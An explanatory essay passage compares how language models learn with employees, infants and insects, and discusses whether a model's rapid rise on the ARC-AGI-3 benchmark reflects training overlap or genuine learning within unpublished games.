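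A manual has limits that a person's memory doesn't. The model has to find the right page, the page takes up part of the input, and the manual can hold only what somebody thought to write. Office staff might record that invoices go out on Fridays but not that one customer needs a phone call first. A manual is easier to correct than the model's weights, though, because its owner can read it and delete a mistake.

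### Recombining old knowledge or learning something new

One interpretation of these results is that models recombine what they learned in training. In March, *ARC-AGI-3* argued that reasoning models do well only where training has given them enough knowledge and a program can check their answers. It added that human reasoning isn't tied to knowledge of a subject in this way.

The foundation also had reason to doubt its earlier tests. While solving an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, Gemini 3 used the correct number-to-colour code, though the instructions hadn't mentioned the code or the name of the test. It had evidently seen many such puzzles. A developer can go further and have a model invent millions of similar tasks, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful attempts. A new puzzle may then differ little from those the model has trained on.

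Developers could do the same with ARC-AGI-3. A rise from 0.50% to 99.9% in six months is roughly what one would expect if they had, but also if models had become better at exploring and had better memory within a task. Outsiders don't know how many similar games were in Astra's training, so they can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

The other interpretation is that leading models now learn new things quickly. The ARC Prize foundation tested Astra on unpublished games. It also rejected games that were too similar, meaning that one program could solve two of them and be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs. The foundation found that Astra built up a compact set of rules and coordinates as it played, such as which point on the screen shortened which coloured piece. Astra could only have learned such details of an unpublished game by playing it, unless the game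 had leaked.

In that sense Astra learned something new. It probably did so by combining familiar ideas, as people do. A tester who realises that a coloured square is a key has used an old idea to understand a new object, much as the infants Sloman and Chappell describe build new actions from stored ones.

It is harder to tell whether a model can form an idea unlike anything in its training. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test this, because its designers deliberately built every game from ideas that people already have. The games also have fixed rules and a definite way to win, unlike office work. ARC Prize points out that the test doesn't represent the complexity of the real world and that Astra's success doesn't make it an AGI.

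### An employee who forgets

A released model resembles a new employee on the first day most closely in its knowledge, which is broad but lacks local facts, such as which customers pay late. With good instructions and a record of earlier work, the model can become useful within a single conversation, sooner than most people would.

A model is less like a new employee after the first day. The employee remembers most of what mattered, while the model starts again from the same weights unless someone has kept notes for it or trained it further. After six months, the employee may know without checking that a supplier's promises are unreliable, but a model working from notes can take this into account only if the notes mention it and the model reads them.

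A current model is much less like an infant. Both start without information about their surroundings, but the model can already talk and count, while the infant has to learn what talking and counting are. The infant also keeps what it learns and builds on it for years.

A language model resembles an insect in that most of its preparation happens before anyone sees it at work. But a honeybee can learn a new scent and fly back to it later without help. A language model with fixed weights and no external memory can't retain what it learned in a conversation after the conversation ends, even though it contains much more information than the bee does.
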